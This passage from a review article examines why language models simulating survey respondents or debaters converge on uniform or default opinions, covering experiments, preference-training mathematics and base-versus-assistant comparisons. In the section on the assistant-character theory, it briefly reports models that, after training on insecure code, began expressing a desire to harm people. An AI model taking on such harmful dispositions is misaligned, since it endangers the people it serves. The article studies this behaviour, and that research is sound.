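There were exceptions. The neutral participant with Llama 3.2 was neutral on abortion, and the Republican ended up more opposed to gun control in the debates on gun violence. Bandaru and colleagues also found some polarisation among allies, which Taubenfeld and colleagues had not. Two partisans from the same party rarely became more extreme when debating alone, but with a neutral participant present, two Republicans did on illegal immigration and two Democrats did on gun violence and abortion. The scores came from Mistral 7B, which had rated racism 8.4 in the earlier study, so its own leaning could have affected them. The neutral persona also wasn't a pure default, because its fuller version included a life story and a list of trusted news outlets.

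People's opinions also move closer together when they talk, so some convergence is realistic. In *DEBATE* (2025), the standard deviation of people's private opinions fell by 0.10 over a discussion, while that of participants simulated with Llama 3.1 8B fell by 0.34. After the model was fine-tuned on human data, the standard deviation for simulated participants fell by only 0.06.

### Scientific truth or the model's own view

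The default view on climate change is also the scientific one. In 2023, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, concluded that simulated people converge on the truth. GPT-3.5 played ten personas, with opinions on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). At each of 100 steps, one persona wrote a tweet and another read it and responded. All 15 topics were questions with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy or whether the sky is blue on a sunny day.

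For each topic, the researchers ran one version with a true claim and one with a false claim. Opinions began evenly spread, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49. In the false versions, the average final opinion was −1.33 and the standard deviation fell to 0.60. In the true versions, the average was +0.52 and the standard deviation fell to 0.66. Opinions narrowed by similar amounts in both versions, but the groups rejected false claims much more firmly than they accepted true ones.

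That asymmetry suggests a second influence. If a pull $r$ toward the truth adds to a general tilt $a$ toward agreement, then $a + r = 0.52$ and $a - r = -1.33$. This gives $r$ = 0.93 and $a$ = −0.41, so the groups combined a strong pull toward the truth with a weaker tilt toward disagreement. Chuang and colleagues suspect that training made the model refute false claims more thoroughly than it endorses true ones. The tilt also resembles the tendency to answer "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in moral dilemmas.

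Even personas that had no contact with others tended to move toward the truth when the researchers questioned them repeatedly. But when all ten personas began by strongly denying that global warming is real, their average moved only from −2 to −1.2, so the group still denied it. When two of the ten accepted it from the start, the group eventually came to accept it. Telling the personas to dismiss anything that contradicted their beliefs preserved most of the disagreement, with a final standard deviation of 1.24 in the false versions and 1.52 in the true ones.

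Every topic in the study had a correct answer, so its results can't distinguish a pull toward the truth from a pull toward whatever the model would say by default. Taubenfeld and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment can distinguish them, and its results favour the second explanation, since the simulated participants became less concerned about climate change after the training even though the science hadn't changed.

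Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separated the influences more formally. Two simulated people discussed one of 12 statements for five rounds. Some statements concerned facts, such as whether the earth is flat, and others were matters of taste, such as whether pizza is better than sushi. The researchers modelled the change in person $i$'s opinion $x_i$ after talking to person $j$ as a sum of four pulls:

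$$\Delta x_i = \alpha(x_j - x_i) + \beta_1(b - x_i) + \beta_2(2 - x_i) + \beta_3(x_1^{\text{start}} - x_i)$$

Each pull is proportional to the distance between the current opinion and a target. In order, the targets are the other person's opinion, the model's own view $b$ on the topic, full agreement with the statement (+2) and the opening opinion of whoever spoke first. The last pull applies only to the second speaker, and all four can fade over the rounds. The researchers also used a negated version of each statement to separate a tendency to agree from the model's own view. Negation reverses the sign of $b$, but a speaker who agrees with everything still moves toward +2.

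In most of the six models, the simulated speakers were drawn most strongly toward the model's own view, which largely matched the answer it gave when asked alone. The other speaker had the second-strongest influence. Most of the movement happened in the first round or two. Grok 4.1 Fast was an exception, with its two speakers staying about as far apart as they had started.

The model's own view need not be true or approved. Brockers and colleagues found that conversations typically settled on a particular point for each topic, and their topics included pizza and the merits of Bach and Stravinsky. When they fine-tuned a model on Telegram messages about climate change that included misinformation, the point moved to match the messages. "The model's default" therefore describes the endpoint of debates better than any of the five candidates, although the default on a given question may well be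 the approved, left-leaning or accurate answer.

### Newer models and neutral answers

A model trained to be politically even-handed might default to a neutral answer on contested policies. That would remove the political lean without restoring disagreement among the simulated respondents.

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) reports results for recent models that bear on the question, although it does not compare models with and without such training. Five personas committed to supporting subsidies for electric cars and five committed to opposing them debated for 20 rounds. After each round, each persona rated six statements, three for subsidies and three against, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from −1 to +1. In a control condition, the personas rated the same statements without discussion.

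| Model | Standard deviation, no discussion | Standard deviation, discussion | Still on assigned side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |

Without discussion, every persona stayed on its assigned side. With discussion, Claude Opus 5's personas lost most of their disagreement and seem to have gathered near the midpoint. Only 20% crossed the midpoint, whereas about half would have if they had all moved to one side. Another 20% left their original side without crossing to the other, which fits a score of exactly 0.

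When a simulated debate between two equal camps ends in the middle, the result could reflect either a neutral default or ordinary compromise. A debate that started with eight supporters and two opponents could distinguish between these explanations, because compromise would leave the group on the supporters' side, while a neutral default would move it to the middle.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also used less committed personas, such as a rural mechanic sceptical of electric cars. With Claude Opus 5, the standard deviation of these personas' opinions fell from 0.47 to 0.14 without any discussion. The personas never heard from each other, so the model must have pulled them toward some shared view rather than the personas reaching a compromise. The standard deviation doesn't show whether that view was neutral. Under the same conditions, GPT-4.1's personas moved further apart, from 0.47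 to 0.60, so a finding about one model's default may not apply to another.

Some recent work still finds a left lean. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that models in political debates were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones. This held across several model families, and when the experimenters varied users' stances independently of their political orientation. Further training on different political material could substantially change which users the models were most receptive to.

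## Explanations offered for the convergence

An explanation has to account for both why simulated answers vary so little and why they converge on a particular answer. Most proposals explain one of these better than the other. They also mostly concern different stages of model development, so several could be true at once. For example, the training text could determine which answer is most likely, and later training could then remove the alternatives.

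### A reward for guessing right

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, argue that models give majority views because training rewards them for matching what the user thinks. ("Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose opinions people adopt without reflection.) Suppose a share $p$ of users hold a view, the rest hold the opposite one, and the model has no information about which kind of user is asking. If the model states the view with probability $q$, its answer matches the user's with probability

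$$r = qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

When $p$ is above one half, the slope of $r$ with respect to $q$, $2p - 1$, is positive, so the match rate is highest at $q = 1$. With $p = 0.6$, a model that copies the split matches 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of users, while one that always gives the majority view matches 60%. The same holds for more than two options, because the match rate is a weighted average of the options' shares and can't exceed the largest share.

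If training rewarded a model only for matching people's answers, a view held by 51% of people would become as universal in the simulation as one held by 90%.

Li and colleagues conclude that next-word prediction creates this incentive, but it doesn't. The loss that a base model's training minimises is, for the same two views,

$$L = -p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = p$. With $p = 0.6$, it is 0.67 when the model copies the split and 1.85 when the model gives the majority view 99% of the time, and it grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1. Next-word prediction therefore penalises a model heavily for leaving out the minority. The argument about matches can only apply to later training that scores whole answers, such as reinforcement learning with an automatic check on whether an answer is right.

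Li and colleagues tested four post-trained models, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1, on two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies. One asked when abortion should be legal, and the other asked what the government should do about unauthorised immigrants. They used 395 personas that combined sex, race, education and religion, and measured the probability of each answer.

On abortion, GPT-4 and the largest Llama put more than 95% of the probability on one answer for 80% of the personas. On immigration, GPT-4 and the two larger Llamas did this for nearly all personas. Among the matching groups of real people, more than 95% of respondents gave the same answer in only 40% of groups on abortion and 30% on immigration. These figures probably overstate how much people agree, because the groups averaged only 16 respondents and any group with a single respondent counts as unanimous.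 On abortion, the two smaller Llamas were no more uniform than people by this measure.

The match rates partly fit the hypothesis. Weighted to represent the population, they were as follows:

| Strategy | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Copy each group's real split | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| The four models | 0.44 to 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Always give each group's most common answer | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The models mostly scored higher than they would have by copying the split in answers. But on immigration, they scored 0.55, about what they would have scored by giving every persona the option that 55% of the whole sample chose, so they may have been matching national opinion rather than the opinion of each persona's group.

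The abortion answers are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. About half of real respondents said abortion should always be a personal choice, and 23% would allow it only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. GPT-4 and the largest Llama mostly gave the first answer when simulating personas with up to three traits. When the persona also included religion, they mostly gave the second. Adding religion lowered GPT-4's match rate for women as a whole from about 0.5 to 0.35.

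Li and colleagues' hypothesis allows for such errors, because a model can only give the view that its training associates with a group, and that association may be wrong. This makes the hypothesis harder to refute. A good test would be to ask the same model what share of the group holds each view. If the model correctly identified a view as the minority one and its simulated respondents still converged on it, a reward for matches could not explain the convergence.

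### How preference training removes a minority view

Preference training usually aims for a high reward while keeping the model close to a reference model, typically the model as it was before this stage. Write $\rho_i$ for the reference model's probability of answer $i$, $r_i$ for the answer's reward and $\pi_i$ for its new probability. Training then maximises

$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i - \beta \sum_i \pi_i \ln\frac{\pi_i}{\rho_i}$$

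The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions, and $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalises departures from the old one. The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the optimum the derivative with respect to each $\pi_i$ equals the same constant $\lambda$:

$$r_i - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_i}{\rho_i} - \beta = \lambda$$

Solving for $\pi_i$ gives

$$\pi_i = \frac{\rho_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_k \rho_k\, e^{r_k/\beta}}$$

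Training multiplies each answer's old probability by an exponential function of its reward. If the reference model is split 60/40 and the 60% answer has a reward 0.5 higher than the other, with $\beta = 0.1$ the odds in its favor rise from 1.5 to $1.5 \times e^5$, or about 223, which makes the new split about 99.6/0.4. The table shows how the share of the 60% answer changes with other values.

| Reward edge of the 60% answer | New share, β = 1 | New share, β = 0.1 |
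|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 80% |
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| −0.5 | 48% | 1% |

The last row shows that the reward can make a minority answer nearly universal. Preference training therefore explains why answers become less varied, but we can't predict which answer will dominate unless we also know what raters like.

Simulated respondents can converge even when the raters disagree. Reward models usually follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two responses' rewards determines how often raters prefer one to the other. A difference of 0.5 means that raters prefer the higher-reward response 62% of the time. Preference training can turn that 62/38 split into near-unanimity among simulated respondents.

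*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the same formula and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, since every answer keeps some probability. The minority answer does keep some, but in the 60/40 example only about four in 1,000 simulated respondents would give it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. Without a penalty, the best strategy is to give the top-scoring answer every time, however small its lead.

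The match-rate argument is a special case of this, in which an answer's reward is the share of users who hold it. For a 60/40 split, the majority answer's reward is 0.2 higher, and with $\beta = 0.1$ its share rises to 92%. For a 51/49 split, its share rises only to 56%. Narrow majorities would therefore stay narrow with a penalty and become universal only in training without one.

### Raters who prefer typical text

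Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a reason why rewards would favour answers that are already common. Research in psychology suggests that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, the reward contains a bonus for typical text, which Zhang and colleagues measure by its probability under a base model:

$$r_i = r_i^{\text{true}} + \alpha \ln \rho_i$$

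Here $r_i^{\text{true}}$ is the answer's actual quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bonus. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi_i \propto \rho_i^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_i^{\text{true}}/\beta}$$

When two answers are equally good, only the power of $\rho_i$ matters, and it has the same effect as lowering the temperature. The less common answer can therefore disappear even if nobody disapproves of it.

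To estimate $\alpha$, *Verbalized Sampling* uses 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. If 0.57 also applied to survey answers and $\beta$ were 0.1, the exponent would be 6.7 and a 60/40 split would become 94/6.

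That is a large assumption, because the raters were judging an assistant's responses, not survey answers. A second test, on four preference datasets, found that base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence that raters prefer typical text, because the preferred responses may also be better written or more accurate, and because GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of the datasets.

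Typicality is a good explanation for convergence where no answer is more respectable than another. When asked to name a US state, Claude Sonnet 4 answered California in 95 of 100 replies. Typicality could also explain the uniform answers on whether a statue and its clay are one thing or two, as long as the uniform answer is also the most probable one under the base models. If post-trained models regularly converged on answers that were less probable under their base models, typicality could not be the main cause.

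More preference data would not remove raters' bias toward conventional responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfect estimate of their preferences would include it. But the paper also found that some models' outputs are more varied than the data they should resemble, so a loss of variety is not inevitable.

### Preference labelling as a survey

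Raters' disagreements can also disappear before training begins. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (2026), D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth compare preference labelling to a survey that falls short of professional standards, because developers choose the raters, tell them in advance how to interpret good behaviour, and filter out or collapse their disagreements. Coaching respondents and discarding minority answers would also produce a consensus in a poll.

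According to Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the people who labelled data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, followed written instructions from OpenAI's researchers. They had also been screened for agreement with the researchers' own judgements.

Keeping only the majority verdict among raters can exaggerate their preference for one response. If 62% of raters prefer a response and three raters judge each pair, that response wins 68% of the majority verdicts, and its reward advantage grows from 0.5 to 0.75.

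D'Alonzo and colleagues base their account on a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017. They compare preference labelling to content moderation, because labelling determines which outputs a developer permits or suppresses. On this view, the answer that simulated respondents converge on reflects the choice of raters and their instructions more than public opinion. Training copies of one model on labels from raters with different instructions could test this. If all the copies converged on the same survey answers, the instructions would not determine those answers.

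### Training against stereotypes and harm

Developers use preference training partly to stop models from expressing prejudice or encouraging harm. This part of the training favours socially approved answers, though preference training in general does not. Chapala and colleagues believe that this part largely explains why simulated respondents lean toward those answers. Such training is reasonable for an assistant but unhelpful in a survey, where some personas should hold prejudiced views.

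In the formula, a prejudiced response gets a much lower reward, so its probability falls close to zero even if it was common in the training text. If training doesn't distinguish the assistant's opinions from a character's, simulated respondents will also stop giving the prejudiced answer, as happened with the man who thought university mattered more for boys.

This account predicts that convergence should be strongest where an answer could offend someone. Simulated answers on wife-beating and racial diversity fit that prediction, but unanimous answers about a film star's kiss or the melting point of aluminium don't, so training against harm can't be the only cause.

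Training against stereotypes should make simulated groups more alike, but they also often differ too much from one another, as Pew's digital twins did. Chapala and colleagues cite research that may explain this. Models express almost no explicit stereotypes, but implicit ones still appear when researchers elicit them indirectly. A model answering a question about taxes as a Black woman or an elderly farmer can still follow a stereotype, even though the question doesn't require it to generalise about either group.

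If safety training narrowed the range of simulated answers, removing its effects should widen it. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered three models' internal activations to stop them refusing requests. The spread of simulated answers then rose in one model and fell in the other two. This is evidence against safety training having the same effect in every model, although a model that no longer refuses requests may still have learned to avoid prejudiced answers.

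### One assistant character playing every part

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic propose that a base model learns to simulate the many people and fictional characters in its training text. In their account, post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mainly talk to it. Marks and colleagues say that others had the idea before them and that they don't know how much of a model's behaviour it explains.

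*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a post-trained model answering a survey as a retired farmer simulates the Assistant playing the farmer, rather than simulating the farmer directly. The same character then plays every simulated respondent, which could reduce the differences between them. A base model has no such intermediary and can draw on the whole range of people in its training text.

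Some of the evidence for the theory is that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on other tasks. Models trained to write insecure code, for example, also began to express a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that training on a response makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. If so, training on polite, careful replies could also give the Assistant the opinions of a polite, careful person, even on subjects the training never covered. Simulated respondents could then lean toward approved answers even if no rater had judged a political opinion.

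Marks and colleagues cite research that found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activations that tracks how much it behaves like an assistant. The Assistant lies at one extreme, close to helpful human professionals. The axis also exists in base models, which suggests that post-training selects a type of character that already existed.

The theory fits several earlier results. A helpful professional would look up the melting point of aluminium even while pretending to be Ms. Huang, and someone acting a part in a long debate might drift back toward their own opinions. But one actor can play many people, and a good one would not play every farmer the same way. To explain why answers hardly vary, the theory must also assume that the Assistant gives its best guess about the farmer each time. The reward for guessing right would be one reason for it to do so.

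Some of the convergence doesn't look like the behaviour of any character, since no plausible person is strongly conservative when the answer options are listed in one order and strongly liberal when the order is reversed. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, which said that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect and then corrected itself. They suspect a strong bias toward answering "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, and treat the error as a flawed portrayal of the Assistant rather than evidence against the theory. The leaning toward "no" in moral dilemmas could be explained the same way, but the theory is hard to refute if any odd result can be called a flawed portrayal.

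If the Assistant character causes the convergence, pushing a model's activations away from it while the model answers as a persona should restore variety and move the answers away from the model's own opinions. Researchers could test this. Grief-Albert and colleagues raise a simpler possibility, that post-training makes all outputs less varied without any character being involved. They suggest checking whether simulations of different groups share the same internal representations, as they would if they passed through a common bottleneck.

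### Skewed training text

The people who write on the internet are not a random sample of the public. Li and colleagues call this the biased sample hypothesis. Some groups have fewer chances to publish their opinions, and some opinions spread further than others. If 60% of people hold a view but 90% of the relevant training text expresses it, a base model trained perfectly to predict the next word will express that view 90% of the time.

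The explanation works best for opinions that people hold but rarely write down. Tolerance of benefits fraud may be one of them, since few Singaporeans would defend it in public. The same explanation could also account for why simulated groups resemble stereotypes, because much of the text about a group comes from outsiders or its most vocal members.

If skewed training text were the only cause, base models would be about as uniform as post-trained ones, and a model's errors would consistently favour the people who write the most. Li and colleagues argue against this explanation by citing Boelaert and colleagues, who found unpredictable errors rather than a steady tilt toward one group's opinions.

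Li and colleagues draw a further objection from their own data. GPT-4's answers about abortion were highly uniform when they asked it to respond as "a man", but varied more when they asked it to play many different kinds of men and pooled the results. The model had evidently learned more than one view. But the text about each kind of man could still be one-sided.

Later training could greatly amplify a modest skew in the text. Suppose 60% of people support a policy but only 45% of the text does. A base model would give 45% support. With the earlier exponent of 6.7, preference training would reduce this to 21% because raters favor typical text. The skew in the text would put the minority view ahead, and preference training would widen its lead.

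### Shrinkage in any prediction

Part of the missing variety may have nothing to do with language models. Suppose a statistician has to predict people's answers on a rating scale from a few of their traits. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average answer among people with the same traits. All of those people get the same prediction, so their disagreements vanish. The variance of the predictions is

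$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{y}) = R^2 \operatorname{Var}(y)$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variance in people's answers $y$ that the traits explain. In the European data, 31 attributes explained 19% of the variance, so even the best possible predictions from those attributes would have a variance ratio of 19%.

Ku and colleagues compared language models with ordinary statistical models on a 2024 Taiwanese election survey. The language models received each person's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, and predicted the answers to 14 others. The figures are the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the real answers, averaged over the questions.

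| Method | Exact answers predicted | Ratio of standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, demographics only | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Random forest, demographics and 28 answers | 58.3% | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |

Two of the three language models kept more variety than the random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. Both kinds of model tended to lose variety on the same questions. The ratio was 0.20 for the random forest and 0.32 to 0.46 for the language models on whether a strong leader who can ignore parliament would be good for the country. All the models kept most of the variety on the previous government's handling of COVID-19, which is closely tied to party loyalty. The language models had an advantage, though, because their prompts included the real distribution of answers to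 each question.

Shrinkage can't explain everything. In Suchecki and Florès's study, the attributes explained more than three times as much variance in Gemini's answers as they would in best guesses on a rating scale. Best guesses among separate options could exaggerate group differences in this way, because they give everyone in a group the majority's answer.

The larger difficulty is that shrinkage doesn't explain why a model would give its best guess every time. A simulation's answers should instead vary as much as those of real people who fit the persona, and a model that gave each answer its correct probability would achieve this at a temperature of 1. Shrinkage also would not explain any consistent lean toward approval that remained after accounting for people's average answers.

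### Where the predictions differ

Asking about a whole population helps distinguish the explanations, because a model can describe disagreement that its individual answers don't show. *Verbalized Sampling* explains that even a model that always returns its most likely reply can return a varied list when asked for several answers with their probabilities. With this kind of request, California fell from 95% to 5% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers, which covered 20 states instead of two. Jang and colleagues also link the gap between describing a range of answers and sampling from it to training that teaches models to follow instructions.

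The table gives what each explanation predicts if it is the main cause.

| Explanation | Base models | Direction of the answer | Questions about whole populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for matches | Keep the split in the training text | The majority view in the group, as the model has learned it | Accurate if training also rewards correct estimates |
| Preference training | More varied than post-trained models | Whatever raters reward, or the most typical answer if rewards are equal | Varied, since one likely reply can list several views |
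| Training against stereotypes and harm | Give disapproved answers more often | The approved answer, mainly on sensitive questions | A smaller lean, since reporting a prejudice is not the same as expressing it |
| One assistant character | Varied, with no shared default character | The Assistant's own view, or its idea of the persona | Fairly accurate, since a helpful assistant would try to get the facts right |
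| Skewed training text | As one-sided as post-trained models | The view that people write most often | Skewed the same way, unless the text includes poll results |
| Shrinkage | Uniform only if they also give best guesses | The average or most common answer among similar people | No loss of variety, since there is no individual to predict |

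## Models compared before and after post-training

The most direct way to test whether post-training causes the convergence is to give the same task to a base model and to the assistant built from it. Under most of the explanations, the base model should give more varied answers, but if skewed training text were the only cause, both models would be equally one-sided.

Base and post-trained models are hard to compare fairly. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so researchers usually prompt the two differently, and the prompt alone could change the answers. Researchers must also choose whether to measure how varied the answers are, how close they come to human answers, or how well the model describes a population. Several apparent disagreements between studies come from these choices.

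### Drawing answers from a stated split

Jang and colleagues ran a test that didn't involve opinions. They told each model how often to give each answer, asked for one answer at a time, and compared 200 answers with the target split. The five targets were an even split over five numbers, a fair coin, a 70/30 split, and two uneven splits over five options. The table gives the average total variation distance from the targets.

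| Model | Base | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

A model that always gave the target's most common answer would average 0.54, the same as Qwen's assistant. A model that ignored the target and spread its answers evenly would average 0.18, slightly better than any of the base models. The instructions had some effect on the base models, since Mistral's came within 0.03 of the 70/30 split. But on the two uneven five-option targets, all three were off by at least 0.30. The base models gave varied answers but were not good at sampling, so post-training mostly removed variety rather than an ability to match the target split.

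Across the OLMo-2 checkpoints, the average distance rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training each added about 0.09, and reinforcement learning added 0.03. Each stage started from the previous one, so these figures don't show how preference training alone would have changed the base model.

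The base models saw three worked examples before each question and the assistants saw none, so the prompt could explain part of the gap. Jang and colleagues dealt with this by changing only the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They took the difference between the tuned and base weights and added a fraction $\alpha$ of it to the base model:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

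Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the base model, $\alpha = 1$ gives the tuned model, and $\alpha = 1.25$ extends the developers' change to the base model by a quarter. Every version got the same prompt with the same examples.

| Average distance from the targets | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base to fine-tuned | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
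| Qwen2.5, base to assistant | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The distance grows with the size of the update, so the chat format can't be the main cause. The format does have some effect for Qwen, whose assistant scored 0.459 with this prompt and 0.540 with its usual chat prompt.

Additional training doesn't always have this effect. A coding version of the Qwen base model, trained on trillions of additional tokens that were not instructions, had an average distance of 0.168, a little better than the original base model's. This is the study's best evidence that the type of training matters, although it comes from a single model.

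### Answering as a person or estimating a population

After post-training, the assistants could still describe a 70/30 split. When Jang and colleagues asked the Llama assistant for a list of 20 answers in one reply, its average distance from the targets was about 0.06, compared with about 0.08 for the base model. The ability to describe a split therefore existed before post-training.

A list works because the model composes it as a whole. The A's it has already written are in its context, and it adds B's until the mix is plausible. In a silicon sample, each call is made without the earlier answers. GPT-4o's lists came out in nearly the same order every time, which would not happen with independent draws, and a "list" of one answer was as bad as an ordinary call.

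The same gap appears with real opinions. GPT-4o answered 100 Pew questions with five-point scales as 100 personas, and its pooled answers differed from the human answers by 0.46. When it instead estimated the whole distribution in a single response, without personas, the error fell to 0.22. Drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question didn't help (0.48), so the error did not come from a poor choice of personas.

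Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, its descriptions were closer to the human answers (0.34) than the pooled personas were (0.49), which suggests that describing doesn't work only on questions the model knows well.

Jang and colleagues also recovered some variety while keeping the personas. They randomly varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt, which cut the error by 21%, to 0.36. The entropy of repeated answers for one persona rose from 9% to 35% of its maximum. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening words had almost no effect. Part of the new variety is presumably option-order bias spread over many calls, which has nothing to do with opinion. But at least some of it is meaningful, because the correlation between the simulated and real gaps between Democrats and Republicans also rose, from 0.57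 to 0.68.

GPT-4o's base model is not public, so Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three matched pairs of open base and assistant models on both tasks. Their 59 questions came from a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality. For individual answers, they prompted the models to respond as a Democrat, a Republican, someone very liberal or very conservative, a Protestant, someone with a high income, or nobody in particular. The base model continued an interview transcript and the assistant followed an instruction, and neither prompt included the answer options. A separate model matched each free-text reply to an option, agreeing with a human annotator 74% of the time.

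| Distance from human answers | Individual answers, base | Individual answers, assistant | Population estimate, base | Population estimate, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models were much better at answering as individuals, even though the assistants ran at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety. Assistants were better at estimating in two of the three pairs. In the version with no persona, the assistants were told to reflect the full range of American opinion, but the Qwen and larger Olmo assistants were still off by 0.43 or more. A single reply cannot reflect a range, and the model generated each reply without access to the other 99.

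An even split over the four options would have scored 0.271, so by this measure the base models were again hardly better than random guessing. They did better on a measure that accounts for how far an answer misses along the scale, beating the even split in 20 of 21 comparisons. They also reproduced fairly well which groups differ most, with a rank correlation between simulated and real distances between groups of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for assistants.

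Base models shrank the gaps between groups to about 70% of their real size, while assistants roughly doubled them. Lost disagreement within groups can produce the doubling by itself, as in the earlier example of two groups whose simulated members all gave their group's majority answer. One possible cause of the shrinkage in base models is that 30% of their answers came from the same mixture whichever group they were simulating, which would reduce every gap to 70% of its real size.

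A model could therefore produce the caricatures in silicon samples by giving the same slightly wrong version of a group's majority view every time, even if it hasn't learned exaggerated beliefs about Democrats or Protestants.

### Where people agree and where they differ

The largest comparison comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, who built a benchmark, SimBench, from 20 datasets of human answers to surveys, moral dilemmas, risky choices and personality tests. They scored a model's predicted distribution $Q$ against the human one $P$ and an even split $U$:

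$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting an even split scores 0. The denominator was averaged over each dataset because it is zero when people split evenly. The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

Across 13 pairs of base and tuned models, tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree. The gain fell almost linearly as disagreement rose, with a correlation of −0.94, and reached zero at about 80% of maximum entropy. For a question with two options, that is a split of roughly 76/24. On more divided questions, tuning tended to make predictions worse.

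Hu and colleagues attribute this to the goals of training, since next-word prediction rewards a model for covering every answer and preference training rewards it for finding one good answer. That may well be right, but another possible explanation is that the base models' answers stay near an even split. Such a model will score well wherever people are evenly split, whatever it has learned about them, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had already shown for census questions. Some base models scored close to what an even split would, such as Llama 3.1 70B at 1.2 overall, although the best base model scored 15.9.

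The base and tuned models also differed in how their answers were collected, not only in training. Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages. This choice was reasonable because tuned models did far worse when the researchers read their token probabilities too, often scoring well below zero. Stating percentages meant that the tuned models were estimating a population, the task that suits them best, yet they still did worse than base models on divided questions. The gap would probably have been larger if the tuned models had given one answer per call.

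Hu and colleagues then tried to separate the good and bad effects of tuning. Tuning lowered the entropy of the predictions by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each unit of entropy was associated with a score 15.6 points higher, so the drop corresponds to a loss of about 1.7 points. The remaining effect of tuning was a gain of 6.5 points, which left a net gain of 4.7. They suggest that the 6.5-point gain comes from following instructions better. Some of it could equally come from the switch to stated percentages, since every tuned model made that switch and no base model did.

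### Twelve countries, stage by stage

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, through the post-training that turned it into the assistant Tulu 3. Tulu 3 has public checkpoints for supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Each checkpoint answered six questions from the World Values Survey in the role of real respondents from 12 countries, for 10,000 answers in all. The personas included each respondent's age, sex, country and religion, and summaries of their values, trust in others and community involvement.

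The temperature was 0, so all the variation comes from differences between personas. "Spread" in the table is the simulated standard deviation divided by the human one. The Western countries are Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, and the others are in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

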